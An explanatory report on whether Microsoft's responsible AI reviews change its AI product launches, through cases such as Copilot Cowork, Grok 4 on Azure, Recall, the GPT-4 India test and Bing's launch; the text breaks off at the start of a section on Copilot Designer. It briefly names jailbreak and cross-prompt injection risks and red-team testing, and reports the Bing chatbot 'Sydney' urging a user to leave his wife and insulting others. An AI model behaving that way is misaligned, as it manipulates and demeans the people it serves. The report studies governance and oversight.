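# Outside assessments of whether Microsoft's responsible AI governance constrains its launches

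## How Microsoft reviews AI before release, and what would count as a constraint

Microsoft builds AI models, sells access to its own and other companies' models through its cloud platform, and puts AI assistants under the Copilot name into its office software, browser and search engine. Its internal "responsible AI" programme reviews these products before release. The programme grew out of six principles that the company formally adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Since May 2024, Microsoft has published a yearly account of how the programme works, beginning with its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024).

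A company can run thorough reviews and still release everything its product teams want, when they want it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Microsoft's reviews change what it releases or when, partly because most of the public detail about the reviews comes from Microsoft itself.

### Who runs the programme, and under what rules

The Responsible AI Council is at the top of Microsoft's review structure. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council, whose members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. It holds quarterly oversight meetings, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* described those meetings as executive oversight of company-wide progress on its commitments, which makes the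 Council sound more like a steering body than a launch committee. The vice presidents are also accountable for whether their own groups follow the rules, but Microsoft's description of that role mentions no power to hold a product back.

The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, handles the daily work of writing policy, advising on legal requirements and running the reviews of high-impact uses. Product groups have their own responsible AI leads and "champions" who help teams prepare. Microsoft reported in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing under an OECD-hosted reporting scheme, that this whole community included more than 540 employees, over half of them full-time.

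Microsoft sets out its rules in the Responsible AI Standard. It wrote the first version in 2019, published a revision in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and rebuilt the Standard in 2025–26 with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. The rebuilt Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents or chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations.

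Outsiders can read the 2022 version in full. Microsoft explains the structure of the rebuilt version in the 2026 report and in a blog post, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), but neither includes the full text. Unless the company has posted it elsewhere, anyone who wants to know exactly what happens when a product fails a test has to rely on the 2022 wording, without knowing whether that clause is still in force.

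### One product's path: Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language and Cowork carries it out, such as sending an email with attachments or arranging a meeting. Cowork went through every stage of review and is a case study in Microsoft's 2026 report.

The process starts with employees answering a few factual questions about a generative AI product. An internal tool uses the answers to assign requirements that fit the product's risk level, so a product that looks low-risk on the form gets lighter treatment. Microsoft says it has added quality control at this step. Under the 2022 Standard, teams also had to complete an Impact Assessment before development started, describing whom the system might affect and how. They had to revisit it at least once a year and before each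 new release stage.

The requirements come next, and they involve mapping, measuring and then managing risks, which means working out what could go wrong, testing for it, and then reducing it. Cowork is an application with agentic abilities, so it would fall under both the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents.

For most products, the team that built the product also tests it. The highest-risk cases go to Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses and who work independently of the product teams. The Red Team ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Compared with the nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026, the 2025 figure is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, though the two periods only partly overlap.

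Cowork was one of the products that got the specialists' attention, because its ability to act on a user's behalf triggered a Sensitive Uses review. Teams must report a system for this extra scrutiny if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare would;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
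- restrict human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assembly.

The review ends in requirements that often go beyond the Standard's baseline. For Cowork, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several main risks: jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules), cross-prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a document or web page that the agent will read), harmful content and inaccuracy. The product team then built custom tests for these risks. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures, baseline or pass mark, so a reader can't judge how close the product came to failing.

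The version that shipped requires the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. It went to customers in Microsoft's Frontier program in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft does not say who approved either date, or whether the product team resisted anything the reviewers wanted.

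### Who can refuse a launch

Neither the 2022 Standard nor the 2026 report names a person or body with a general power to refuse a launch. They contain a few narrower provisions, some of which could stop a product.

The firmest rule covers restricted uses, a list of applications that the Office of Responsible AI maintains. Under the new deployer chapter, deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", but that chapter covers only other companies' applications. For AI in general, Microsoft used softer language in its 2025 filing, where restricted uses face "specific restrictions, typically on AI development or deployment". Microsoft also added some restricted uses to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, so a refusal on those grounds reflects the law at least as much as Microsoft's own judgement.

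For ordinary cases, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) requires a team to "secure all required approvals" from the reviewers of its Impact Assessment before development starts. A reviewer who withholds approval can presumably block the project. But the team's own part of the company designates the reviewers, and they first approve a plan, long before there is a finished product to examine.

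Later, teams measure the product against Responsible Release Criteria, thresholds they define themselves. Despite their name, these criteria don't necessarily block the release of a product that misses them. If a system falls short on human oversight, or on how well people can understand its outputs, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. The clause doesn't bar release in the meantime. If a system falls short on reliability, the team reassesses the system's intended uses and updates the documentation. The Standard contains no release criteria for outputs that stereotype or demean people. Teams instead evaluate the risk, rework the design and publish information about the risk that remains.

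The closest thing to a veto applies to some Sensitive Uses. When such a use carries extra quality requirements and the system can't meet the criteria, the Office of Responsible AI "will review the results and decide how to proceed". Its options surely include saying no, and may include relaxing the criteria, since the next sentence requires teams to document any changes to them.

For its most capable models, Microsoft promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to pause work on any model whose risks it can't sufficiently mitigate, and it set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review frontier models before release. For everything else, the default response to a failed test, at least under the 2022 text, is to release with a plan. The Office can choose a stronger response in sensitive cases, and the yearly figures are the obvious place to check how often it does.

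### What the review counts can and cannot show

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. It has counted over 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019. In the latest year, more than 30% of these cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

Comparisons with earlier years are rough. Microsoft reported more than 1,300 generative AI cases for calendar 2024, and its HAIP filing gave 396 Sensitive Uses cases for the same year. Between 2024 and the latest twelve-month period, which starts eighteen months later, generative AI reviews rose by around 90% and Sensitive Uses cases by about 14%. Generative AI made up 77% of Sensitive Uses cases in 2024, up from nearly 70% in 2023 according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI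 Transparency Report*, a news summary of the first report. The most natural explanation is that Microsoft was shipping a lot more generative AI. The company also changed its rules for sorting products by risk during the latest period, which could have moved cases from one review route to another.

The Council can't be deciding most launches. It meets four times a year, and with nearly 2,500 reviews a year it would have to get through more than 600 at each meeting, or over 110 if it took only the Sensitive Uses cases. It might decide a few contested launches, but Microsoft describes no such case in the 2026 report. Any refusals must come mostly from the Office of Responsible AI and reviewers in the product divisions.

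Microsoft's 2026 report doesn't state how many launches reviewers refused, delayed or changed, and neither does the 2025 report's chapter on release decisions. Without that count, nobody can calculate how often review constrains a launch. The closest public figure to the number of launches reviewed is the total of 2,500 products, which would be the same whether reviewers had altered none of them or all of them.

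Even the second number is uncertain. In different parts of the 2026 report, Microsoft describes the 2,500 as features or products it reviewed, as releases it assessed, and as cases teams submitted for guidance. These inconsistent descriptions make it hard to tell whether any submissions were never released, which would help show whether review constrains launches. A case also need not be a new product. In 2024, many involved a team switching to a newer model or adding languages, and some products probably come back for review several times as they move from preview to general release.

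Counts can also understate the influence of review, because a team that knows what reviewers will reject may never propose it. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that review is weak or that it influences teams before they submit a proposal. Microsoft itself wrote in the HAIP filing that it does not see rising case numbers as "a sign of success in and of itself".

Microsoft could publish more about its pre-release reviews. Its 2026 report gives a full breakdown of problems that people report after release. The company's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. It classed 28% of cases as not a vulnerability, 21.3% as information disclosure and 13% as AI-derived harm. A similar table for pre-release reviews, with rows for approved as submitted, approved with conditions, postponed, withdrawn and refused,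 would answer much of the question of whether governance constrains launches, even without product names.

### A test for constraint

In the absence of such a table, the evidence has to come from individual episodes, and it helps to fix in advance what counts. Call something a constraint if the governance process stops, delays or materially changes a launch that the product team would otherwise have made. For any given episode, that means asking:

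- Did the launch stop, slip or change, or did it go ahead with more documentation?
- Did this happen before release or after?
- Did Microsoft's internal review cause it, or did pressure from customers, journalists or regulators?

Documentation alone doesn't count as a constraint, however useful it is to customers. Withdrawing a product after a public outcry may be right, but it is evidence that public pressure works, and it suggests that reviewers missed the problem or let it through.

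Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, fits this definition fairly well. Microsoft writes that the product team added safeguards to meet requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must review and sign off on each draft before it enters a patient's record. Internal review therefore changed the product before release. The case is weaker on the last part of the definition, because a team building software for hospitals might well have required a radiologist's signature anyway.

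In November 2024, Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a separate switch for web search. Microsoft added it after the product was already in use, because customers had asked for finer control over what the assistant sent to the web.

Cowork is harder to classify. The approval prompts look like a material change, but Microsoft credits the product team with adding them and does not say whether a reviewer required them. The company presents phased release as its plan, so the gap between March and June would count as a delay only if someone could show that the team had wanted an earlier date.

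That kind of proof rarely appears in a company's own case studies, which describe what shipped but not what the team first proposed. It is more likely to come from a former employee, an internal schedule, or a product that Microsoft held back or withdrew while its competitors kept selling theirs.

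## The case that governance changes what Microsoft releases

The best public evidence that review can hold a product back is Microsoft's handling of Grok 4, a language model built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft was preparing to sell the model through Azure AI Foundry, the part of its cloud service where business customers choose and run AI models. Most of those customers had to wait nearly twelve weeks after xAI's own release, and a reporter learned much about why.

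### Grok 4: a delay before release

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to get the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 onto Azure unusually fast, and then to have Grok 3 ready for the company's developer conference in May. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), a newsletter for The Verge, reported that Microsoft was preparing to launch Grok 4 as well when the Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft's testers then spent July attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and one source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft planned a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a launch to all of them.

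This case fits the test for a constraint well. The launch slipped before release, and Nadella had just rushed out two other models, which makes it unusually clear what would have happened otherwise. The cause is more mixed. A public scandal raised the alarm, but it concerned xAI's chatbot on X, and the test results that followed were Microsoft's own.

This evidence calls for caution. Warren's sources are anonymous, and Microsoft wouldn't give him a statement from a named spokesperson. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to keep Nazi output away from the large businesses it sells to, so its sales staff might have wanted the same delay without any responsible AI programme.

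On 29 September 2025, Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available to Azure customers. Its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, describes a month of joint safety work with xAI and a content filter that is on by default. Three other Grok models were already on the platform, including two faster variants of Grok 4, so Microsoft had held back Grok 4 itself but not the whole Grok family.

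Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that even after the extra work, the company's evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it sells directly. The model carried a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft sold it anyway and told customers to run their own evaluations before using it in production.

Later versions followed a similar course, with firmer conditions:

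- Grok 4.1 Fast went into public preview in February 2026. Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, wrote for Microsoft that the model might carry more risk than others on Azure, and that Microsoft's deployment included a safety prompt customers can't switch off. Grok 4 itself left preview the same day.
- For Grok 4.3, Microsoft requires customers to use both safety instructions and its content filter. It concedes in the model card, Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". The card also reports significantly higher jailbreak success rates than for other models. Microsoft still offered the model in preview.
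- Grok 4.6 is also in preview. Microsoft's *grok-4.6* contains no safety comparison with other models, which could mean that the model improved or that Microsoft stopped publishing the comparison.

The warnings in the model cards are only documentation, but the compulsory safety prompt seems to be a constraint, since it changes what customers can buy. Microsoft's evaluators therefore appear to have some power over when a model goes on sale and on what terms. The Grok record is much weaker evidence that they can keep a model off the platform, because Microsoft kept selling models it had rated as less safe.

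### Microsoft's own examples

Grok is unusual because there is an outside account of what happened before release. For Microsoft's own products, the company is usually the only source for this information. Its 2026 transparency report describes several cases in which testing led to changes.

One of the better examples concerns image generation. While testing MAI-Image-1, a model it launched in autumn 2025, Microsoft found that the model could put children into pictures when the prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The company made its filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. For the successor, MAI-Image-2, central evaluations before the public preview on Foundry led the team to add filters and tighten the rules on images of children. Microsoft therefore describes a material change before release that made the product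 somewhat worse for ordinary users, which is what one would hope to see from a working review. But the product team made the changes, and nothing in the account suggests that it disagreed with them or would have shipped without them.

Copilot Health raises the same problem in a more sensitive setting. It lets users combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. In a Sensitive Uses review, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main dangers: Copilot might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without knowing enough about the user. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight.

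The team designed the product with those dangers in mind. Copilot Health favours sources that meet a credibility framework from the National Academy of Medicine, shows answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments, and asks follow-up questions if the user agrees. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped test it. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

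All of this is sensible, and a reviewer may well have insisted on some of it. But Microsoft doesn't publish the test results or identify any feature the team would have left out without review. It says the age limit reflects who took part in its user research, and that the gradual rollout is a way to collect feedback and make the product more useful. Software companies often release products in stages for ordinary engineering reasons, so, as with Copilot Cowork, calling this rollout a delay would require evidence that the team wanted to launch sooner or to more people.

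Academic researchers with access to insiders could supply that kind of evidence. An early study of Microsoft's ethics governance appears in *Decision Points in AI Governance* (2020), written by Jessica Cussins Newman at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. One of its three case studies covers Aether, the internal committee that advises Microsoft's leaders on AI ethics. The study predates every release decision discussed here, so it can help show how the company set up its governance but not whether reviewers changed these products.

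### Face analysis: a product withdrawn

The clearest case of Microsoft giving something up dates from June 2022. The company sold other firms a face-analysis service that could guess a person's emotional state, age and gender, and detect smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. Thurrott's *Microsoft to Limit Access to its Facial Recognition Technologies* reports that Microsoft closed these features to new customers on 21 June 2022 and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023.

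Microsoft kept selling facial recognition itself but began requiring customers to get approval, under rules set out in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. New customers had to apply, and Microsoft would judge both the customer and the intended use. Existing customers would lose access if they did not get approval within a year.

These decisions cost Microsoft sales, since it was turning away buyers for a product it had already built. Mui (2022) reported in Fortune that the company's stated reason was the risk of "subjecting people to stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services". Mui noted that companies had used this type of technology to monitor job applicants during interviews.

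Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*, a New York Times article, pointed out that activists and academics had been raising concerns for years, and described Microsoft as acknowledging some of them. Those years of criticism hadn't removed the features, but Microsoft acted on the day it announced its revised Responsible AI Standard. That timing suggests the rule-making process led Microsoft to act on a long-standing complaint. It reflects less well on the first version of the Standard, which had been in place since 2019 while Microsoft went on selling emotion inference.

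The withdrawal was also narrower than some coverage implied. BetaNews' *Microsoft to retire some facial recognition technology* quoted Microsoft's promise not to offer "open-ended API access" to technology that infers emotions from faces. An API lets developers build a service into their own software, so the promise covers selling emotion inference as a general-purpose component, but not obviously more controlled uses. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* urged people to read that phrase carefully, and summed up the research group's reaction as "Azure may be out, but it's not a slam-dunk".

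Strictly speaking, none of this constrained a launch, because the features were already on sale. But anyone who wanted to buy them after June 2022 was in effect refused.

### Recall, and the objection that critics did the work

Microsoft also changed the launch of Recall before release, but for a less reassuring reason. The feature takes regular screenshots of a user's activity on a Windows PC so that the user can search them later. Microsoft planned to offer it as a preview on its new Copilot+ PCs from 18 June 2024.

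Security researchers raised concerns about Recall before Microsoft changed it. Kevin Beaumont warned that an attacker could steal a user's entire history with a few lines of code, according to THE Journal's *After Making AI Recall Feature Opt-In, Microsoft Postpones Its Release* (2024). On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that opening the screenshots would require a Windows Hello check, such as a face or fingerprint scan. Microsoft also said in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that it had encrypted the search index, so the version it had been about to ship presumably lacked that protection. Within a week it had postponed the broad preview and limited the first release to volunteers in its Windows testing programme.

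Microsoft delayed Recall and changed it substantially before general release, but the sequence of events suggests that outside researchers were the cause. Microsoft's internal process had already led to a June launch date for a version that SC Media's *Microsoft's AI Recall feature postponed to address security concerns* describes as on by default. Even Microsoft itself gave little credit to responsible AI governance. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft postpones Recall*, it tied the new protections to its Secure Future Initiative, a separate security programme.

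This lets a sceptic argue more generally that Microsoft changes products when outsiders embarrass it, as many companies with no responsible AI programme do. Face analysis had critics for years before Microsoft acted, and the Grok delay began with a scandal on X.

Part of the answer is that criticism and governance can work together. Critics can't withdraw a product from Azure. Someone inside Microsoft has to take the complaint seriously, decide how to respond and make product teams comply, and the 2022 Standard gave the company a way to do that. A defender could add that journalists never hear about ideas dropped early, so the public mostly hears about cases where review came late or failed. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence that governance works, because a company whose reviewers never objected to anything could make the same argument.

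The objection holds for Recall but only partly for face analysis. It is weakest for Grok 4, because Microsoft's own testers found problems in the model before it became generally available on Azure. Grok 4 is therefore the one fairly good public example of Microsoft's governance restraining a product before launch, and Microsoft went on to release it.

Responding to critics still protects people, provided the critics can see the product. Researchers could examine Recall in detail before Microsoft released it, but they can't see what a customer does inside a private cloud account.

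### The Israeli military case: rules on customer use

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A 2025 case involving an Israeli intelligence unit tested whether the company could enforce that rule. The case didn't involve a product launch, so it can't show a constraint as defined here, but it shows how Microsoft applies its governance to a large customer.

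In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Azure to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft announced a new review nine days later. On 25 September it told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

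The press supplied the crucial information. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the memo announcing the decision, Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access, because the company doesn't look at customers' content in this type of investigation. The Guardian's article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, says the decision "results directly" from the newspaper's investigation, and Smith's memo largely supports that claim. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (AP News, 2025) notes that the Associated Press had also reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure earlier that year.

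The effect of staff protest is harder to judge. Workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that August, and The Guardian described pressure from both employees and investors. Protest probably made it harder for Microsoft to do nothing. The worker campaign No Azure for Apartheid asked the company to end all ties with the Israeli military, but Microsoft cut off only specified services to one unit and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

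The internal review then confirmed parts of the story and gave Microsoft grounds to act. It found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, which the company could examine without breaching customer privacy. The May review may have missed the significance of those records because it asked about targeting and harm rather than surveillance, but in any case Microsoft asked about surveillance only after the newspaper's report.

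Enforcement also came late. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. They said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after the move began.

The investigation ended in June 2026 with the same factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that the law firm Covington & Burling never examined the contents of the military data, and that the final report left out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The digital rights group EFF complained that the public had to guess at the link between the investigation and the reported firing of Microsoft Israel's general manager.

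Microsoft has promised changes that could make its checks happen earlier, including tougher review of national security work before it signs a contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also reports plans for closer oversight of employees' foreign security clearances and continuing checks in conflict zones. If Microsoft turned down a contract under the new rules, that would be far better evidence than the 2025 cut-off that governance constrains it in advance. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that a year after the encampment, the protest's organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military.

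## The case that commercial pressure prevails

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without first getting approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft initially denied this but later admitted it, so outsiders can be confident that a model reached the public without a required review. The rest of the case for commercial pressure mostly concerns reviews that missed something or executives who wanted to move fast, which are real problems but don't show that anyone bypassed a review.

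### The India test

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review a model like this before anyone outside Microsoft and OpenAI used it. Microsoft explained in *AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, that it had agreed capability thresholds with OpenAI, and that a model crossing one would trigger a review before its first release. Staff from both companies prepared a file for the board on how they had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then did its own second review of the finished product.

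Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and cited GPT-4 as one model that had gone through them. It didn't mention in that passage that some Bing users had got an early version first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation public. He told Kevin Roose of The New York Times (2024) that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had put the unreleased GPT-4 into a version of Bing it was quietly testing in India. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

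Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially said the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he reversed himself and said Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial on live users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

Microsoft had admitted this by June 2024, when the blogger JL reposted the updated Times article, which includes the reversal. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, wrongly places the admission almost two years later, after a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. Part of the confusion may come from syndication, since the NZ Herald ran the first version of the Times article, with the denial and no correction. Microsoft's mistaken denial briefly made a true allegation look weak. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers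 saying?*, a Platformer newsletter written while the denial still stood, said that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was one Microsoft called false.

Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI advised against the test. Roose did not report this, and the site may have confused it with a warning OpenAI reportedly gave before the main Bing launch.

Later reporting adds more about OpenAI than about Microsoft. In The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Windows Central summarises a Wall Street Journal account that matches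 The New Yorker's on the missing approval and on how a director found out.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for very advanced AI, testified about the incident in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Although she didn't think the model itself posed a great risk, she thought the precedent mattered because companies need reliable safety processes before models become more dangerous. Musk, whose lawyers called her, runs a competing AI company, but Microsoft had conceded the central fact long before the trial.

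Campbell's reading seems about right. A small trial of an early model probably did little harm, but it shows that Microsoft could give the public access to a frontier model without the board's knowledge. Nobody has reported any consequence for doing so. Kokotajlo's broader claim, that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down, is one former employee's impression and harder to check.

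It would help to know who at Microsoft approved the trial, and whether the Office of Responsible AI knew about it. A search team may have treated it as a routine experiment, without realising that a new model needed the board's sign-off. That would be less damning than deliberately avoiding review, but the board was supposed to catch new models whether or not product teams asked for sign-off.

OpenAI's leadership caused problems for the joint board too. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. One director later learned that it had approved only one of them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had also wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip a safety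 board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra's court report, the lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this, so the expert's criticism doesn't establish that it happened. These episodes reflect on Altman more than on Microsoft, but they make the joint board a less convincing check on either company, because a review body has little power if executives can misreport its decisions or tell staff they don't need a review.

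### The Bing launch of February 2023

Microsoft reviewed the AI-powered Bing before opening it to the public on 7 February 2023. Shaw told Roose that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the GPT-4 technology. Microsoft (2023) described months of work with the model and credited the Office of Responsible AI, engineering teams, Microsoft Research and Aether, its internal ethics committee. In the summit paper, Microsoft said that specialists had repeatedly attacked the application before the limited preview, and that other testers had looked for harm in ordinary use.

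Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on its unreleased model. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. This is some evidence of commercial haste, but the warning isn't public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI asked for a delay or only listed known weaknesses.

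The chatbot soon referred to itself by its internal code name, Sydney, and became hostile or strange in long conversations. It told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

The limits changed the product a lot, but Microsoft imposed them after release and after much embarrassing coverage, so they don't count as a constraint on the launch. In the summit paper, Microsoft listed them alongside content filters and a gradual release as steps for managing Bing's risks, and a reader could easily mistake them for a precaution in place from the start.

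On 15 February, Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision" people using Bing for "social entertainment", as quoted in Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. It's hard to see why the reviewers missed this, since people chat with chatbots for fun and like to provoke them. In 2016, Microsoft had taken down another chatbot in less than a day after it began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter.

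Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could reveal problems like Sydney's. Kevin Scott, the technology chief, told Roose that they "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises this approach and quotes a similar remark by Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president. The executives' argument has some merit, because a red team has limited hours, while a large public can spend far longer steering a chatbot into strange behaviour.

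But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that similar faults had surfaced in public testing in India in November 2022. A user named Gupta complained on a Microsoft forum that the bot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". When she suggested sharing screenshots, it called that "a futile and desperate attempt". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the customer service representative who replied on the forum didn't seem to know what product they were talking about.

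Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The evidence doesn't show that the board would have caught Sydney if Microsoft had sought its approval for the GPT-4 trial. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using earlier models, and Shaw later said the GPT-4 results were only mixed in, so Gupta may have been arguing with an older system. The board or its predecessor also approved the GPT-4 technology before the main launch, and users still encountered Sydney.

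If the justification for testing on the public is that users will find the faults, someone has to read their complaints. Missing those complaints reflects quite badly on the quality of Microsoft's review. It is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than OpenAI's warning, because a company in no hurry could also have missed them.

### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton first reported the closure in the newsletter Platformer. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already cut it to around seven. Microsoft dismissed the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts.

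Platformer also obtained audio of a meeting held after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very, very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures remained the same.

In April 2023, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of The New York Times reported on an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, even if its lead was sometimes a matter of weeks.

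Microsoft replied to Platformer that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. The company's later figures support this. *Governing AI*, its policy paper for India, reports nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and the company's 2025 count was higher. Even allowing for part-timers, a drop of seven or 30 people is small compared with those totals.

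Headcount addresses only part of the criticism. Employees told Platformer that the team's job was to turn broad principles into design decisions, which is different from filling in or approving an assessment. For example, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and it suggested blocking prompts that used living artists' names. Platformer reported that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the team's proposals, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns. The team's warning led to a modest constraint if Microsoft was right, while Platformer's account would mean that the product team heard the advice and shipped anyway.

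Neither account shows that the tool skipped a mandatory review, and the closure doesn't show that any product did. Montgomery's remarks are more useful evidence, because he was explaining a decision to his own staff and had no reason to exaggerate the pressure for outsiders. They show that senior leaders wanted speed and that this affected who did ethics work, but they don't identify a particular release that reviewers wanted to stop.

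### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

A year later, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, complained about one of the company's products. In his own time, he had been testing Copilot Designer, an image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Hayden Field reported for CNBC that Jones sent letters to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024.

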